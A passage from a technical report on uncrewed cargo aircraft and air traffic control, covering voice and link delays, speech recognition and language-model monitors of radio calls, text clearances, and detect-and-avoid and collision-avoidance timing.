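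Delay also affected how the remote pilots avoided traffic. Every run included one aircraft that did not show on the controller's radar, so the remote pilot had to see it on the detect-and-avoid display and ask the controller for a turn. In seven runs, the alert reached its most urgent level before the remote pilot had dealt with the intruder. This happened in five of the 16 runs at 2,000 ms, two of the 16 at 400 ms, and none at 900 ms. These counts are weak evidence alone because they are small and do not rise steadily with delay. They are more believable given the remote pilots' explanation that they sometimes had to wait for a gap on the frequency or repeat a call that another transmission had blocked. In one busy run, other transmissions blocked both of a remote pilot's calls, and the remote pilot turned before telling the controller.

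The researchers think they underestimated the effects. The people playing the other pilots were more patient than real ones, step-ons did not cut off the sound as they can on a real radio, and the link delayed only voice, not commands or position reports. Only one uncrewed aircraft was in the sector. With eight pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect at 900 ms. The team says that finding no major harm at 400 and 900 ms does not verify that those delays are safe.

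Still, the result suggests that a single limit for all airspace is unnecessarily crude. A satellite link might be adequate in a quiet sector over Nevada but a nuisance on the approach to San Francisco. For delays near two seconds, the team suggests remedies including wider spacing, a cap on the number of uncrewed aircraft in a sector, and separate voice channels.

### Timing a 450 MHz link

The control link accounts for more than half of the estimated delay and is the part an operator can choose. The FAA paid AURA Network Systems to measure the delay on a link that uses licensed frequencies near 450 MHz. The benchmark was DO-377B, RTCA's standard for control links, which limits one-way delay to 198 ms on average and 238 ms for 99% of transmissions.

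In June 2025 the team put a remote pilot's station in the pilots' lounge at Mayville, North Dakota, and flew a drone over a farm about five miles away. Voice went over the internet to a radio tower at Buxton and from there to the drone. GPS-synchronised equipment at both ends timed a recording sent in each direction. It took an average of 152 ms going up and 170 ms coming down. Assuming that the delays followed a bell curve, AURA estimated that 99% would be no longer than 175 ms going up and 193 ms coming down. The slowest of the 68 downward trials took 199 ms, slightly longer than that estimate but well within the standard.

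Adding the roughly 175 ms that NASA estimates for the rest of the path gives about 325 to 345 ms, which would be under the FAA's 390 ms. That sum mixes measurements with estimates. AURA did not time the VHF leg because the FAA's technical centre had covered it in a separate report.

The drone was also a poor stand-in for a cargo aircraft. During preparation, its 10-watt VHF radio interfered with its control link so badly that it could not operate. The engineers fixed this by fitting ferrite chokes, which suppress stray signals, and by moving cables and antennas. Interference then spoiled the VHF sound whenever the drone was in the air, so they ran every VHF test with it on the ground. AURA argues that a larger aircraft has room to keep the radios apart, which is reasonable, since crewed aircraft do this every day. But the engineers never tested the whole relay in flight.

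The team also had forty pilots listen to recordings to check whether people could understand the voices. In one test, the pilots picked the word they had heard from six that rhymed or nearly matched, such as "hold", "cold" and "told". In the other, they filled in missing details of controllers' phrases, such as altitudes and headings.

| Route of the voice | Rhyming words correct | Controllers' phrases correct |
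|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot to drone, control link only | 92% | 89% |
| Drone to remote pilot, control link only | 94% | 95% |
| Controller to drone, VHF only | 73% | 92% |
| Remote pilot to controller, full relay | 82% | 92% |
| Controller to remote pilot, full relay | 68% | 83% |

The worst results came in the direction from controller to remote pilot, which carries the instructions. After the rhyming test on the full relay from the controller, listeners rated themselves as understanding about half of what was said, so AURA's summary is generous in describing the voice as clear and intelligible in all scenarios. Much of the loss arose on the ordinary VHF leg, not on the new link. Live conversation went better, though the participants were reading from a script. In 18 of 33 ratings at the remote pilot's end, participants reported understanding everything, and in the rest they reported understanding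 at least most of it.

Controllers' phrases are the fairer test of how well a remote pilot hears, because a pilot knows roughly what to expect after "descend and maintain". Even so, a remote pilot who gets one detail in six wrong will depend heavily on the readback to catch the mistakes.

### What software needs in order to answer for itself

If software on board replaced the remote pilot in this chain, it could listen to the VHF radio directly, which would remove the control link's delay. The software would also have to do what the remote pilot does between hearing an instruction and entering it. Suppose the controller says, "Caravan Three Charlie Bravo, turn left heading two seven zero, descend and maintain four thousand".

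The software first has to turn sound into words. Researchers measure its accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a word error rate of 61% for a general-purpose OpenAI speech model on 250 calls from Pittsburgh-Butler, an airport without a tower. The rate fell to 34% when the researchers also gave the model the airport's name, its runways, common phrases and a list of nearby aircraft.

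Getting a third of the words wrong is still a high error rate, but word error rate doesn't reflect how much each error matters. A program that drops every "uh" scores badly without losing any meaning, while transcribing runway "zero one" as "one nine" adds only two wrong words but identifies the wrong runway.

Next the software has to work out whom the call is for. Small aircraft make this difficult, because the pilot of N123AB may call it "Cessna Two Three Alpha Bravo" or just "Skyhawk". The list of nearby aircraft helped even more here: a language model identified the speaker in 94.8% of the Butler calls with the list and 63.6% without it. An aircraft listening for its own call sign has an easier job, but it must not answer a call meant for another aircraft with a similar one.

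It then has to extract the command. *AIRHILT*, a simulator that Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025) built for testing cockpit assistants, turns "N123AB, cleared for takeoff runway one nine" into a call sign, an action and a runway number. The Butler team's system only labeled what the pilot meant to do, such as land or join a particular leg of the circuit around the airport, and it chose the right label 82.8% of the time. If errors in identifying the speaker and in choosing the label were unrelated, both would be right in a little under four calls out of five.

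The monitor that Luvini and colleagues described in August 2026 takes this the furthest on real controllers' traffic. It transcribes each call, uses a language model to fit the words to a fixed list of instructions and replies, and matches the call sign to an aircraft on the surveillance track. It then checks whether the pilot read the instruction back and the aircraft followed it. The overall score was 0.85, but scores varied widely between language models. The team marked 12 real violations, and the counts here follow from its precision and recall figures.

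| Language model | Violations found, of 12 | False alarms | Typical time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, answering directly | 11 | 3 | 1.6 s |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning first | 7 | 2 | 38 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 6 | 0.3 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, answering directly | 4 | 6 | 0.46 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, reasoning first | 4 | 2 | 3.9 s |

Reasoning before answering cut Gemma's false alarms from six to two without changing the number of violations it found, but it made the larger Qwen model find four fewer and become far too slow for a radio conversation. The best model took 1.6 seconds, which would fit within a human pilot's usual pause. All of these are fairly small models that run on one workstation, so stronger ones may well do better. But the three hours of recordings from Allegheny County Airport near Pittsburgh contained only twelve violations, mostly faulty readbacks. That is little evidence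 for ranking the models, since finding one more or one fewer would noticeably change a score. Even with a second set from seven other airports, the recordings contained only 38% of the kinds of routine event that the monitor can recognise, and no emergencies or runway incursions.

To test emergencies, the team replayed two accidents from the investigators' reports. In the Comair case, the monitor warned of the wrong runway 19 seconds before impact, after the take-off run had begun. That is encouraging, although the researchers knew what had gone wrong when they chose the cases.

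A monitor discards a call when it fails to interpret it or match the call sign. That is acceptable for a monitor, but an aircraft that did the same would ignore an instruction.

After extracting an instruction, the aircraft must decide whether to follow it, a check human pilots make almost without thinking. Four thousand feet may be below the hills ahead, the new heading may point into a thunderstorm, or the aircraft may be unable to descend as fast as instructed. Some checks only compare the instruction with a map or a performance table, but others require knowing where other traffic is. *AIRHILT* includes a case in which the tower clears an aircraft to land on runway 01, the pilot reads back runway 19, and the controller says "roger" anyway, then clears another aircraft for take-off on 01. Garib and colleagues combined the radio transcript with camera images and position reports to catch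 such conflicts, and their assistant gave its first warning about 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Speech recognition may account for much of that delay. It took 5.9 seconds on average from the transmission, which may include the time the speaker spent talking. The team had not optimized for speed. They tested one family of runway conflicts, with ten simulated runs of each type, and ran no controlled trials with pilots or controllers.

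The spoken readback, which mostly repeats what the controller said, should be generated from the command that the software is about to fly. Software that repeated the transcript could correctly say "four thousand" while its autopilot was set to fourteen thousand, and the controller would have no way to know. Generating the readback from the command lets the controller hear a mistake made at any step between receiving the instruction and setting the autopilot.

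Finally, the software has to request clarification when its confidence is low. The *AIRHILT* assistant does this when its confidence in the extracted details falls below 0.8, a threshold the researchers set by trial and error to balance missed conflicts against needless warnings. If the threshold is too low, the aircraft may act on details it has extracted wrongly, and if it is too high, the aircraft will keep transmitting "say again" on a frequency that may already be congested.

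Understanding radio calls also helps with traffic that no controller is managing, like the trainer at an untowered airport. Sangeetha and colleagues used the Butler pilots' announcements to predict where each aircraft would be two minutes later. On a week of complete recordings, their model's average error was 0.49 kilometres, against 1.39 for an earlier model that used only flight paths and wind. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the radio calls. In a cleaner test, retraining the same model without the calls added 0.6 kilometres to the error. Another team's larger model, which used no radio calls, outperformed Sangeetha's on two comparable weeks, with errors of 0.40 and 0.48 kilometres against 0.71 and 0.69. Nobody has yet combined the larger model with radio calls.

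Even the smallest of these errors is close to the 1,500 feet (0.46 kilometres) that detect-and-avoid standards set as the minimum distance near an airport. The scoring also understates the typical error, because it counts only the closest of ten guesses. The work covers one airport, and the researchers have not connected it to anything that steers an aircraft. They also leave open how software should compose its own radio calls.

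None of these three systems has answered a working controller, and Merlin's answered only a mock one over Rhode Island.

### Clearances that arrive as text

A text clearance avoids most of these problems. The message goes to one flight, so no one has to make out a spoken call sign, other transmissions cannot block it, and a two-second delay does not matter because the text stays on the screen. A person or an automated system must still check that the clearance makes sense and accept it.

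Airlines already work this way for part of each flight. Under controller-pilot data link communications, a controller sends messages from a standard set and the crew answers with a standard reply such as "wilco" (will comply) or "unable". Many airliners receive their route clearance this way before leaving the gate, and in some airspace controllers also send routine changes of altitude or frequency. They give urgent instructions by radio. An older system, pre-departure clearance, sends the route as text but does not accept a reply.

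Smaller operators have mostly gone without either system. The FAA's *Information Exchange through Mobile Applications* (2022) explains that where neither is available, controllers have to give instrument clearances by voice, and that at airports without a working tower, pilots must also arrange their release and cancel their flight plans by voice. AOPA's *App could deliver IFR clearances to mobile devices* (2017) reported that getting a clearance at such an airport could take several minutes and that pilots might misspell the names of points along the route.

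The FAA's answer is Mobile Clearance, which it has been developing with the research organisation MITRE since 2016. It sends the clearance to one of two flight-planning apps, ForeFlight or Garmin Pilot. The FAA's *Mobile Clearance* page compares it with the older systems:

| | Pre-departure clearance | Data link departure clearance | Mobile Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Flights with a registered call sign | Airlines | Private, business and charter flights |
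| Can the controller revise it? | No, one clearance per airport every 24 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot's reply | None | Sent as text | "Accept" or "wilco", sent as text |

According to Garmin (2026), the option appears in the app within 30 minutes of departure at airports that support it. The pilot opens a session, receives and reviews the clearance, and answers "wilco". The app then draws the route on its map and can pass it to compatible equipment in the aircraft. The controller still decides on the route and the pilot still decides whether to accept it, but the pilot doesn't have to copy it down by ear.

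Text could replace many spoken clearances. The FAA counts about 44,000 requests a day to depart under instrument rules, more than half of them spoken. Its deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, gave a lower figure in AOPA's *FAA enables ATC clearance via EFBs*, saying roughly 15,000 clearances a day could become text. He may have counted only those the new tool could handle.

Testing with real flights began at airports around Houston in May 2026. The FAA (2026) announced in July that it had added Appleton in Wisconsin and New Century AirCenter in Kansas, with more cities planned for the autumn. The agency intends to end the evaluation in February 2027 and begin deploying the finished tool nationwide. *Coming in 2027* (Daleo, 2026) reports that FAA officials repeated the early-2027 date at a business aviation convention in October. Garmin expects the rollout to continue in phases through 2028.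 The FAA has published no error rates or step-on counts from the trials, so the promised drop in readback mistakes is reasonable to expect but not yet confirmed.

The FAA describes Mobile Clearance as a tool for general aviation pilots and does not mention uncrewed aircraft. In principle it would suit a remote pilot well, because the message could reach the pilot's desk over the internet without passing through the aircraft. The control station would then have to load the route into the aircraft, as the app can do for a pilot in the cockpit.

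The app covers only the route clearance before departure and, at some airports, cancelling the flight plan after landing. The FAA plans to let pilots at untowered airports obtain their release through it too, but has not set a date. Taxiing, crossing a runway, taking off and landing still require voice communication. The agency recommends that a pilot who has received the clearance by text call the ground controller and say "N12345 has ATIS Charlie and our mobile clearance" before asking to taxi. On an uncrewed aircraft, that call and the controller's answer would still go through the relay.

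## Avoiding a collision when there may be no time to ask

If another aircraft is flying straight at the uncrewed one, the remote pilot may not have time to request a new clearance and wait for the answer. A pilot in a cockpit who sees traffic at close range turns first and explains afterwards. A remote pilot sees only symbols on a display, so the writers of standards for detect-and-avoid equipment had to decide in advance how many seconds must remain for the pilot to ask first.

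### Ask at 55 seconds, turn at 25

The American standard is DO-365, which RTCA first published in 2017. The equipment finds other aircraft using their transponders, the positions they broadcast and an onboard radar. Software then predicts whether any of them will come too close, which is called a loss of well clear. The display colours the headings and altitudes that would lead to a conflict, and the remote pilot picks one that would not.

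*An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, a 2018 NASA presentation by Rorie, Monk and colleagues, describes the two alerts that determine whether the remote pilot contacts the controller before manoeuvring. A corrective alert comes about 55 seconds before loss of well clear, with a yellow symbol and the spoken words "Traffic, Avoid", and the pilot calls the controller to agree a manoeuvre. A warning alert comes about 25 seconds before, in red, with the words "Traffic, Maneuver Now", and the pilot manoeuvres at once and tells the controller as soon as practicable.

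Who decides whether the aircraft may leave its cleared path therefore depends on the time left. The controller decides until the warning and the remote pilot decides after it, but the software never does. *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability* (Fern, 2016) quotes the draft standard, under which a pilot with no time to coordinate is "authorized to deviate in order to remain well clear". RTCA writes equipment standards, not law, so the legal permission has to come from the flight rules.

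How often a remote pilot should expect these alerts depends on the airspace. *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, by Bleakley and Sunil, describes the international scheme. In Classes A to C, controllers separate an instrument flight from all other traffic, so an alert there often means that somebody has made a mistake. In Classes D and E, controllers separate it only from other instrument flights, and the remote pilot must avoid visual flights, sometimes with traffic information from the controller. In Class G, the remote pilot must avoid all other traffic.

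### What counts as well clear

For a pilot on board, "well clear" is a matter of judgement, and the American right-of-way rules put no number on it. Software needs numbers. Away from airports, two aircraft have lost well clear when all three of these hold at once:

- If neither turns, they will pass within 0.66 nautical miles (about 4,000 feet) of each other horizontally.
- They are within 450 feet of each other vertically.
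- A measure of the time left, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

The 450-foot vertical limit fits the way American air traffic is layered. Visual flights normally cruise 500 feet above or below the altitudes that instrument flights use, so the two can pass without counting as a conflict.

Plain tau is the distance between two aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing. It works badly when one aircraft creeps up on another. At a closing speed of 20 knots, 35 seconds corresponds to only 0.19 nautical miles, and a slight turn at that distance could bring the aircraft together. Modified tau corrects for this by building in a minimum distance:

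modified tau = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × c)

Here r is the distance between the aircraft, c is the closing speed and D is 0.66 nautical miles. Modified tau counts as zero once the aircraft are closer than D. In the 20-knot case, modified tau reaches 35 seconds at 0.76 nautical miles, four times the distance at which plain tau does. The correction makes little difference at high closing speeds.

### Head-on at 300 knots

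Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft and a light aircraft are flying towards each other at 7,000 feet, each at 150 knots. They close at 300 knots, or one nautical mile every 12 seconds. They lose well clear where

(r² − 0.4356) × 12 ÷ r = 35

which gives r = 3.06 nautical miles. In 55 seconds the aircraft close 4.58 miles and in 25 seconds 2.08 miles, so the alerts come at 7.64 and 5.14 miles.

The light aircraft has a transponder that reports its altitude, and the cargo aircraft also carries TCAS II, the collision avoidance system fitted to airliners. At this altitude, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory when modified tau falls to 25 seconds, with D set at 0.55 nautical miles. With these values, the same formula gives a range of 2.2 miles for the advisory.

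| Distance apart | Seconds until they meet | Event if neither aircraft turns | Who decides what the cargo aircraft does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 miles | 92 | Corrective alert | The controller, when the remote pilot asks |
| 5.1 miles | 62 | Warning alert | The remote pilot, who then reports |
| 3.1 miles | 37 | Loss of well clear | The remote pilot |
| 2.2 miles | 27 | Resolution advisory | TCAS II, with the remote pilot or autopilot carrying out its order |

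The remote pilot has 30 seconds between the two alerts to ask for clearance. That is enough for one ordinary exchange, but if another transmission blocks the call, or the controller replies "stand by", the warning may come before the clearance.

A modest turn is still enough at that point. If the remote pilot needs eight seconds to send the command and the aircraft turns at three degrees a second, a 20-degree turn makes the two aircraft pass about 0.7 miles apart, provided the light aircraft keeps flying straight.

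If the light aircraft had no transponder, the cargo aircraft could find it only by radar. According to Bleakley and Sunil, the radar has to detect traffic at about six miles, closer than the 7.6 miles at which the corrective alert was due. FAA's *TSO-C212a* (2025) notes that DO-365 has a separate definition of well clear for aircraft without transponders, and that definition allows later alerts.

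### Do these numbers still hold?

The figures above come from the first edition. The version in force is DO-365C with its amendment, Change 1. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* reports that the FAA adopted this version in an order effective 26 February 2026. According to RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026), Change 1 only widens the choice of radars. The next revision, due in December 2026, is to add a class of equipment for a collision avoidance system designed for helicopters and air taxis. Neither Change 1 nor the next revision concerns the en-route alert times.

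Published accounts disagree about those times, though. Bleakley and Sunil, who worked from the 2021 edition, put the corrective alert at 75 seconds and the warning at 55. These are probably the earliest times at which a system may raise each alert, with 55 and 25 seconds being more typical. In the head-on case, a system set to the earliest times would raise the corrective alert at 9.3 miles and the warning at 7.6. The remote pilot would have only 20 seconds to ask for permission before turning without it, at the distance where a system set to the typical times would first alert its pilot to call.

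### Do remote pilots ask at the right moment?

NASA ran a series of simulations while the committee was drafting the standard, partly to find out whether the red warning was needed. Some people involved wanted to reserve red alerts for imminent collisions.

Fern compared two of these simulations. In the earlier one, pilots received a yellow alert about 70 seconds before they would lose well clear and no further alert until they had lost it. In the later one, they received a yellow alert at 75 seconds and a red warning at 25. When a conflict first appeared with more than a minute left, pilots in both simulations usually got the controller's approval before turning (77% and 73% of the time). When it appeared with less than 15 seconds left, pilots without the red warning waited for approval in 47% of cases, against 20% for pilots who had it. Slow responses accounted for 79% of the losses of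 well clear that were the pilots' own fault in the earlier simulation and 13% in the later one.

This comparison is loose because the displays also differed in other ways. The later simulation gives an idea of how long asking takes. Depending on the display, pilots sent their first manoeuvre to the aircraft an average of 18 to 27 seconds after a corrective alert, and 8 to 10 seconds after a warning. They had up to 50 seconds between the alerts, so they may have hurried less than pilots with 30 seconds would. Even so, a pilot who took 27 seconds would barely finish before the warning in the head-on case.

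Monk, Fern and colleagues, in *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, ran a cleaner test. They divided fifteen experienced pilots into three groups, which differed only in the warnings they received. Each pilot flew a simulated MQ-9 Reaper, a large military uncrewed aircraft, through four 45-minute scenarios. Each scenario contained 15 encounters that would end in a loss of well clear unless the pilot acted. An encounter first appeared with 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 seconds left. The results for the 15-second and 25-second encounters, in which pilots should turn without asking, were:

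| What pilots received at 25 seconds or less | Average time to send a manoeuvre | Called the controller first | Lost well clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow alert only | 12.6 s | 76% | 47% |
| Yellow symbol and "Maneuver Now" | 8.9 s | 42% | 41% |
| Red symbol and "Maneuver Now" | 8.1 s | 12% | 16% |

Pilots were responsible for 79 losses of well clear across the experiment, and in 60 of them the pilot had called the controller when there was no longer time to do so. With 35 seconds or more left, there were only three losses in about 540 planned encounters, although pilots called the controller first in most of those encounters. Pilots with the full set of alerts were also the most likely to call when they had time, doing so in 94% of the less urgent encounters. The red warning apparently made them more willing to ask early, because they could trust it to interrupt them.

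The groups were small, and much of the middle group's poor result came from two pilots who had one bad run each. The controller was also a member of the research team, whose only job was to answer. But the differences between the first and last groups are large, and they agree with Fern's figures. The results support 25 seconds as a point for pilots to stop asking, though they do not show that it is the best one.

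### Why the rule breaks down near a runway

Around an airport, aircraft routinely fly within 0.66 miles of each other. A pilot landing by eye usually flies a downwind leg, which runs parallel to the runway in the direction opposite to landing. At the airport NASA simulated, one of these legs was half a mile from the runway, so an aircraft on it would trigger alerts on an uncrewed aircraft making a normal approach.

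Rorie and colleagues tested 18 pilots, each flying an instrument approach, a visual approach and a standard landing circuit. They scripted 216 conflicts and compared three versions of the display, which showed neither corrective nor warning alerts, only warnings, or both. The system recorded when each alert was due even if the pilot couldn't see it.

| Display | Average response to a corrective alert | Average response to a warning | Alerted aircraft that led to a loss of well clear |
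|---|---|---|---|
| Neither alert | 38.4 s | 25.2 s | 39% |
| Warnings only | 31.8 s | 17.7 s | 35% |
| Both alerts | 28.0 s | 18.4 s | 34% |
| Earlier en-route simulation | 18.3 s | 10.0 s | 3% |

The choice of display made no significant difference, but the location did. While the uncrewed aircraft was on final approach, 82% of the aircraft that triggered a corrective or warning alert went on to a loss of well clear. Pilots hesitated because so many alerts were for harmless traffic, and 60% of the aircraft that triggered an alert were not part of any planned conflict. The corrective alert was also of little use as a cue to call the controller, because in 63% of the encounters that reached a warning it had lasted less than 15 seconds or had not appeared. Pilots got approval for at most 22% of their manoeuvres in any variant, compared with 48% of first manoeuvres in the en-route simulation.

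The standard now uses the smaller distance of 1,500 feet near airports and, according to Bleakley and Sunil, gives only warnings there. In the edition they tested, the prescribed response on approach is to abandon the landing and fly the missed approach. The aircraft does not need to ask first, because its approach clearance already authorises that climb.

A fixed response also has drawbacks. In one of Bleakley and Sunil's simulations, a helicopter turned towards the runway too early and came up behind and above the uncrewed aircraft. The remote pilot climbed as prescribed, which brought the two closer together. A small left turn would have been easier and safer, and the pilot of an overtaking aircraft is supposed to give way anyway. Bleakley and Sunil recommend letting remote pilots choose another response. That seems right, although the NASA results suggest that having more to decide near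 the runway would slow pilots down.

### Why a resolution advisory overrides the controller

If the detect-and-avoid system and the remote pilot both fail, TCAS II is the last protection against a collision. It sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate how soon each aircraft will be at its closest. When that time gets short, it instructs the aircraft to climb, descend or limit its vertical speed. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends.

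The pilot obeys an order from TCAS even if a controller has just said the opposite. The reason is a collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich, who was working two positions alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

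Either set of orders would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The danger arose because the controller and TCAS were giving orders at the same time, but the controller's screen did not show the advisories and TCAS cannot detect instructions given by radio. Pilots therefore need a rule about which to follow, and ICAO now instructs them to follow the advisory.

FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives American crews the same advice. They should begin to respond to a resolution advisory within five seconds, or within two and a half if the system strengthens or reverses it. The advisory takes precedence over clearances, instructions and right-of-way rules. Only a few more urgent dangers, such as a stall or rising ground, take precedence over it. Once the crew has reported the advisory, the controller must not issue instructions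 that contradict it. The controller is not responsible for separating the aircraft from other traffic while it is manoeuvring, but becomes responsible again when, for example, it has returned to its assigned altitude.

The same guidance gives two good reasons for following TCAS II over the controller. The aircraft's altitude data may be fresher than the controller's, and in American airspace a controller learns of an advisory only when the crew reports it. However, TCAS II issues no advisories about aircraft that do not report their altitude, so it could still direct an aircraft towards a glider it has not detected.

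### Putting TCAS II on an uncrewed aircraft

A remote pilot with both a detect-and-avoid system and TCAS II could receive two conflicting red alerts. Rorie and Fern, in *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how an RTCA working group dealt with this. A TCAS II order to climb or descend always appears and takes priority, and the display hides the detect-and-avoid system's altitude advice while that order is active. The detect-and-avoid alerts replace the caution that TCAS II would normally give before an advisory, because that caution is meant to make a pilot look out of the cockpit window, which a remote pilot cannot do.

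Rorie and Fern tried this with ten pilots, six who flew uncrewed aircraft and four who flew commercially. The pilots mostly obeyed the advisories, and did so within the five seconds the FAA expects of crews on board. That is much quicker than the eight seconds in Monk's experiment, presumably because a pilot who is told to climb doesn't have to choose a maneuver.

### ACAS Xu, and what a slow link does to the pilot's five seconds

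ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system designed for uncrewed aircraft. It belongs to a family called ACAS X, which is meant to succeed TCAS II. It differs from TCAS II in three ways that matter here:

- It can order a turn as well as a climb or descent. Many uncrewed aircraft climb slowly. For a simulated turboprop, Bleakley and Sunil had to cut the climb that an advisory demands from 1,500 feet a minute to 500.
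- It issues orders about all the traffic the aircraft can detect, including aircraft without transponders that only the radar has found.
- According to an entry on GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of technical standards, it merges the detect-and-avoid warning and the collision avoidance order into a single event.

With the basic equipment, the remote pilot responds to a warning by choosing a heading or altitude. Because of the merger, ACAS Xu issues the warning with a manoeuvre already selected, and the remote pilot only carries it out or declines to.

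RTCA published the ACAS Xu standard in December 2020, and DO-365 includes a class of equipment built around it. RTCA (2024) planned a revision to add the functions for use near airports.

It is less settled whether the aircraft may carry out the order by itself. Some airliners' autopilots already fly resolution advisories automatically, and the FAA accepts this as long as the crew monitors the manoeuvre and can take over. But its guidance on this excludes uncrewed aircraft. In June, the FAA (2026) listed its guidance on detect and avoid for uncrewed aircraft as unfinished, with an estimated completion date of 26 June 2028. Until it is finished, there is no general American answer, and the agency presumably decides for each aircraft it approves.

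The delay on the control link is the best argument for automation. If a geostationary satellite link delays data as much as voice, the remote pilot sees the advisory about 0.7 seconds late, and the pilot's command takes another 0.7 seconds to reach the aircraft. That leaves the pilot about 3.6 of the five seconds allowed to notice, understand and act. If the advisory then reverses, the pilot has about one of the 2.5 seconds allowed. On a link with a two-second delay each way, those 2.5 seconds would run out before the pilot's response to a reversal could reach the aircraft.

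An aircraft that responds on its own avoids this delay and can respond even when the link has failed. Bleakley and Sunil simulated such a failure with TCAS II connected to the autopilot. The uncrewed aircraft lost its link after take-off and met a departing Boeing 737, whose pilot ignored his own advisory as the researchers had instructed. The uncrewed aircraft descended by itself, avoided the 737 and returned to 3,000 feet. The remote pilot was on the telephone to the controller and did not know this had happened.

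The participants agreed that an uncrewed aircraft should return to its earlier altitude after such a manoeuvre. It might meet the same traffic again, but staying where the advisory left it could block several altitudes or leave it below controlled airspace. The researchers also want the controller to telephone the remote pilot about the advisory when there is time.

Automatic response is therefore easiest to defend for the last half-minute. The case for automating the earlier warning alert is weaker, because the remote pilot usually has time to choose and the system predicts conflicts from the aircraft's present course without knowing its planned route. In one simulation, an aircraft surveying an area beside an airway received a corrective alert about an airliner. The remote pilot saw on the display that the survey aircraft's next planned turn would resolve the conflict and did nothing, and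 the turn resolved it about 20 seconds later. Software that turned the aircraft at every alert would have left the survey line unnecessarily.

### Does an unannounced turn only move the problem?

Controllers object that a remote pilot who turns without asking may avoid one aircraft but fly into the path of another that the controller had deliberately placed there.

Bleakley and Sunil's study describes one such case, simulated in the airspace around Rotterdam. General Atomics, which makes the uncrewed aircraft, paid for the research, and the Dutch aerospace centre NLR ran the simulations. The uncrewed aircraft was level at 14,000 feet when an airliner above it mistakenly started down. The corrective alert came only 18 seconds before the two would be closest, so the remote pilot turned left without asking for clearance. A few seconds later, the airliner's TCAS ordered a climb, and its pilot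 obeyed. The uncrewed aircraft also received an advisory, but it only told the remote pilot to monitor the vertical speed, and the pilot didn't notice it.

The turn surprised the en-route controller, who had expected a climb or descent because his screen showed that advisories were active. It took the aircraft three miles off course, the minimum radar separation, and he said that this could have caused conflicts with other traffic. The turn also proved unnecessary, since the airliner's climb resolved the encounter. But the remote pilot could not have known that the airliner's crew would follow their advisory, and the turn raised the closest horizontal distance from 0.3 to 0.7 miles. With 18 seconds left, calling the controller first would not have been realistic.

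The example also shows that an alert can be misleading. The remote pilot had received the yellow alert, for which the rule is to ask first, but the airliner had steepened its descent so suddenly that there was no time to ask. The rule is based on the assumption that aircraft will roughly keep to their present paths. When one doesn't, the pilot has to judge from the display how much time is left, as this pilot did.

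A more common problem is that the controller is already dealing with the conflict. In NLR's earlier round of simulations, in November 2020, controllers often spotted a conflict and began to resolve it at about the time the detect-and-avoid system raised its alert. Remote pilots then called to report traffic that the controller was already handling, which added to the workload. Detect-and-avoid systems also do not coordinate their turns with the other aircraft as two TCAS II units do, so a remote pilot's turn and a controller's instruction to the other pilot could cancel each other out, as happened at Überlingen. Bleakley and Sunil advise remote pilots in controlled airspace to listen briefly after a corrective alert before calling, and to manoeuvre in response to that alert only with a clearance.

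Following that advice uses up part of the 30 seconds. A pilot in the head-on case who listened for ten seconds would have 20 left to call, get an answer and send the turn. Earlier alerts would give more time, but Fern points out that wider thresholds also produce more unnecessary manoeuvres, each of which disturbs the controller.

The objection is strongest near airports, where the remote pilots in Rorie's study made 92 full circles and other turns close to the runway. The tower controller rated the pilots' behaviour as appropriate overall, but he raised concern about these turns and often complained that nobody had told him about the traffic or the manoeuvre. Controllers could tolerate one such aircraft, but neither NASA nor NLR tested what happens when several uncrewed aircraft in the same sector receive warnings within a minute of each other. NLR still plans to study encounters between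 uncrewed aircraft.

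## Lost links and emergencies: acting without an answer

A remote pilot who turns to avoid traffic without asking can explain the turn to the controller a moment later. If the radio or control link fails, the aircraft has to fly on and land without that conversation. Procedures for uncrewed aircraft build on an earlier rule for crewed flights whose radios fail.

### When a crewed aircraft's radio fails

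The American rule is section 91.185, which the eCFR's *IFR operations* reproduces. It applies to instrument flights. A pilot who is in weather good enough for visual flight, or who later comes out into it, continues by eye and lands as soon as practicable. A pilot who stays in cloud follows a plan fixed in advance:

- The pilot flies the route in the last clearance. If the controller was steering the flight by headings, the pilot goes straight to the point those headings were leading to. If there is no assigned route, the pilot flies the one the controller said to expect, or else the one in the flight plan.
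- On each part of the route, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the one the controller said to expect, and the minimum for instrument flight there.
- The pilot leaves the clearance limit at the time the controller gave for a further clearance, or on arrival if the controller gave none. The descent and approach then begin as close as possible to the arrival time worked out from the flight plan.

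Suppose a controller clears a flight at 7,000 feet to a point 40 miles short of its destination. The controller tells the pilot to expect 9,000 feet ten minutes after departure and a further clearance at 2:20 pm. The radio fails five minutes after take-off. The pilot stays at 7,000 feet for another five minutes, then climbs to 9,000. Where the route crosses hills and the minimum altitude is 10,000 feet, the pilot climbs to 10,000 and afterwards returns to 9,000. At the clearance limit, the aircraft holds until 2:20, then flies to the point where the approach begins.

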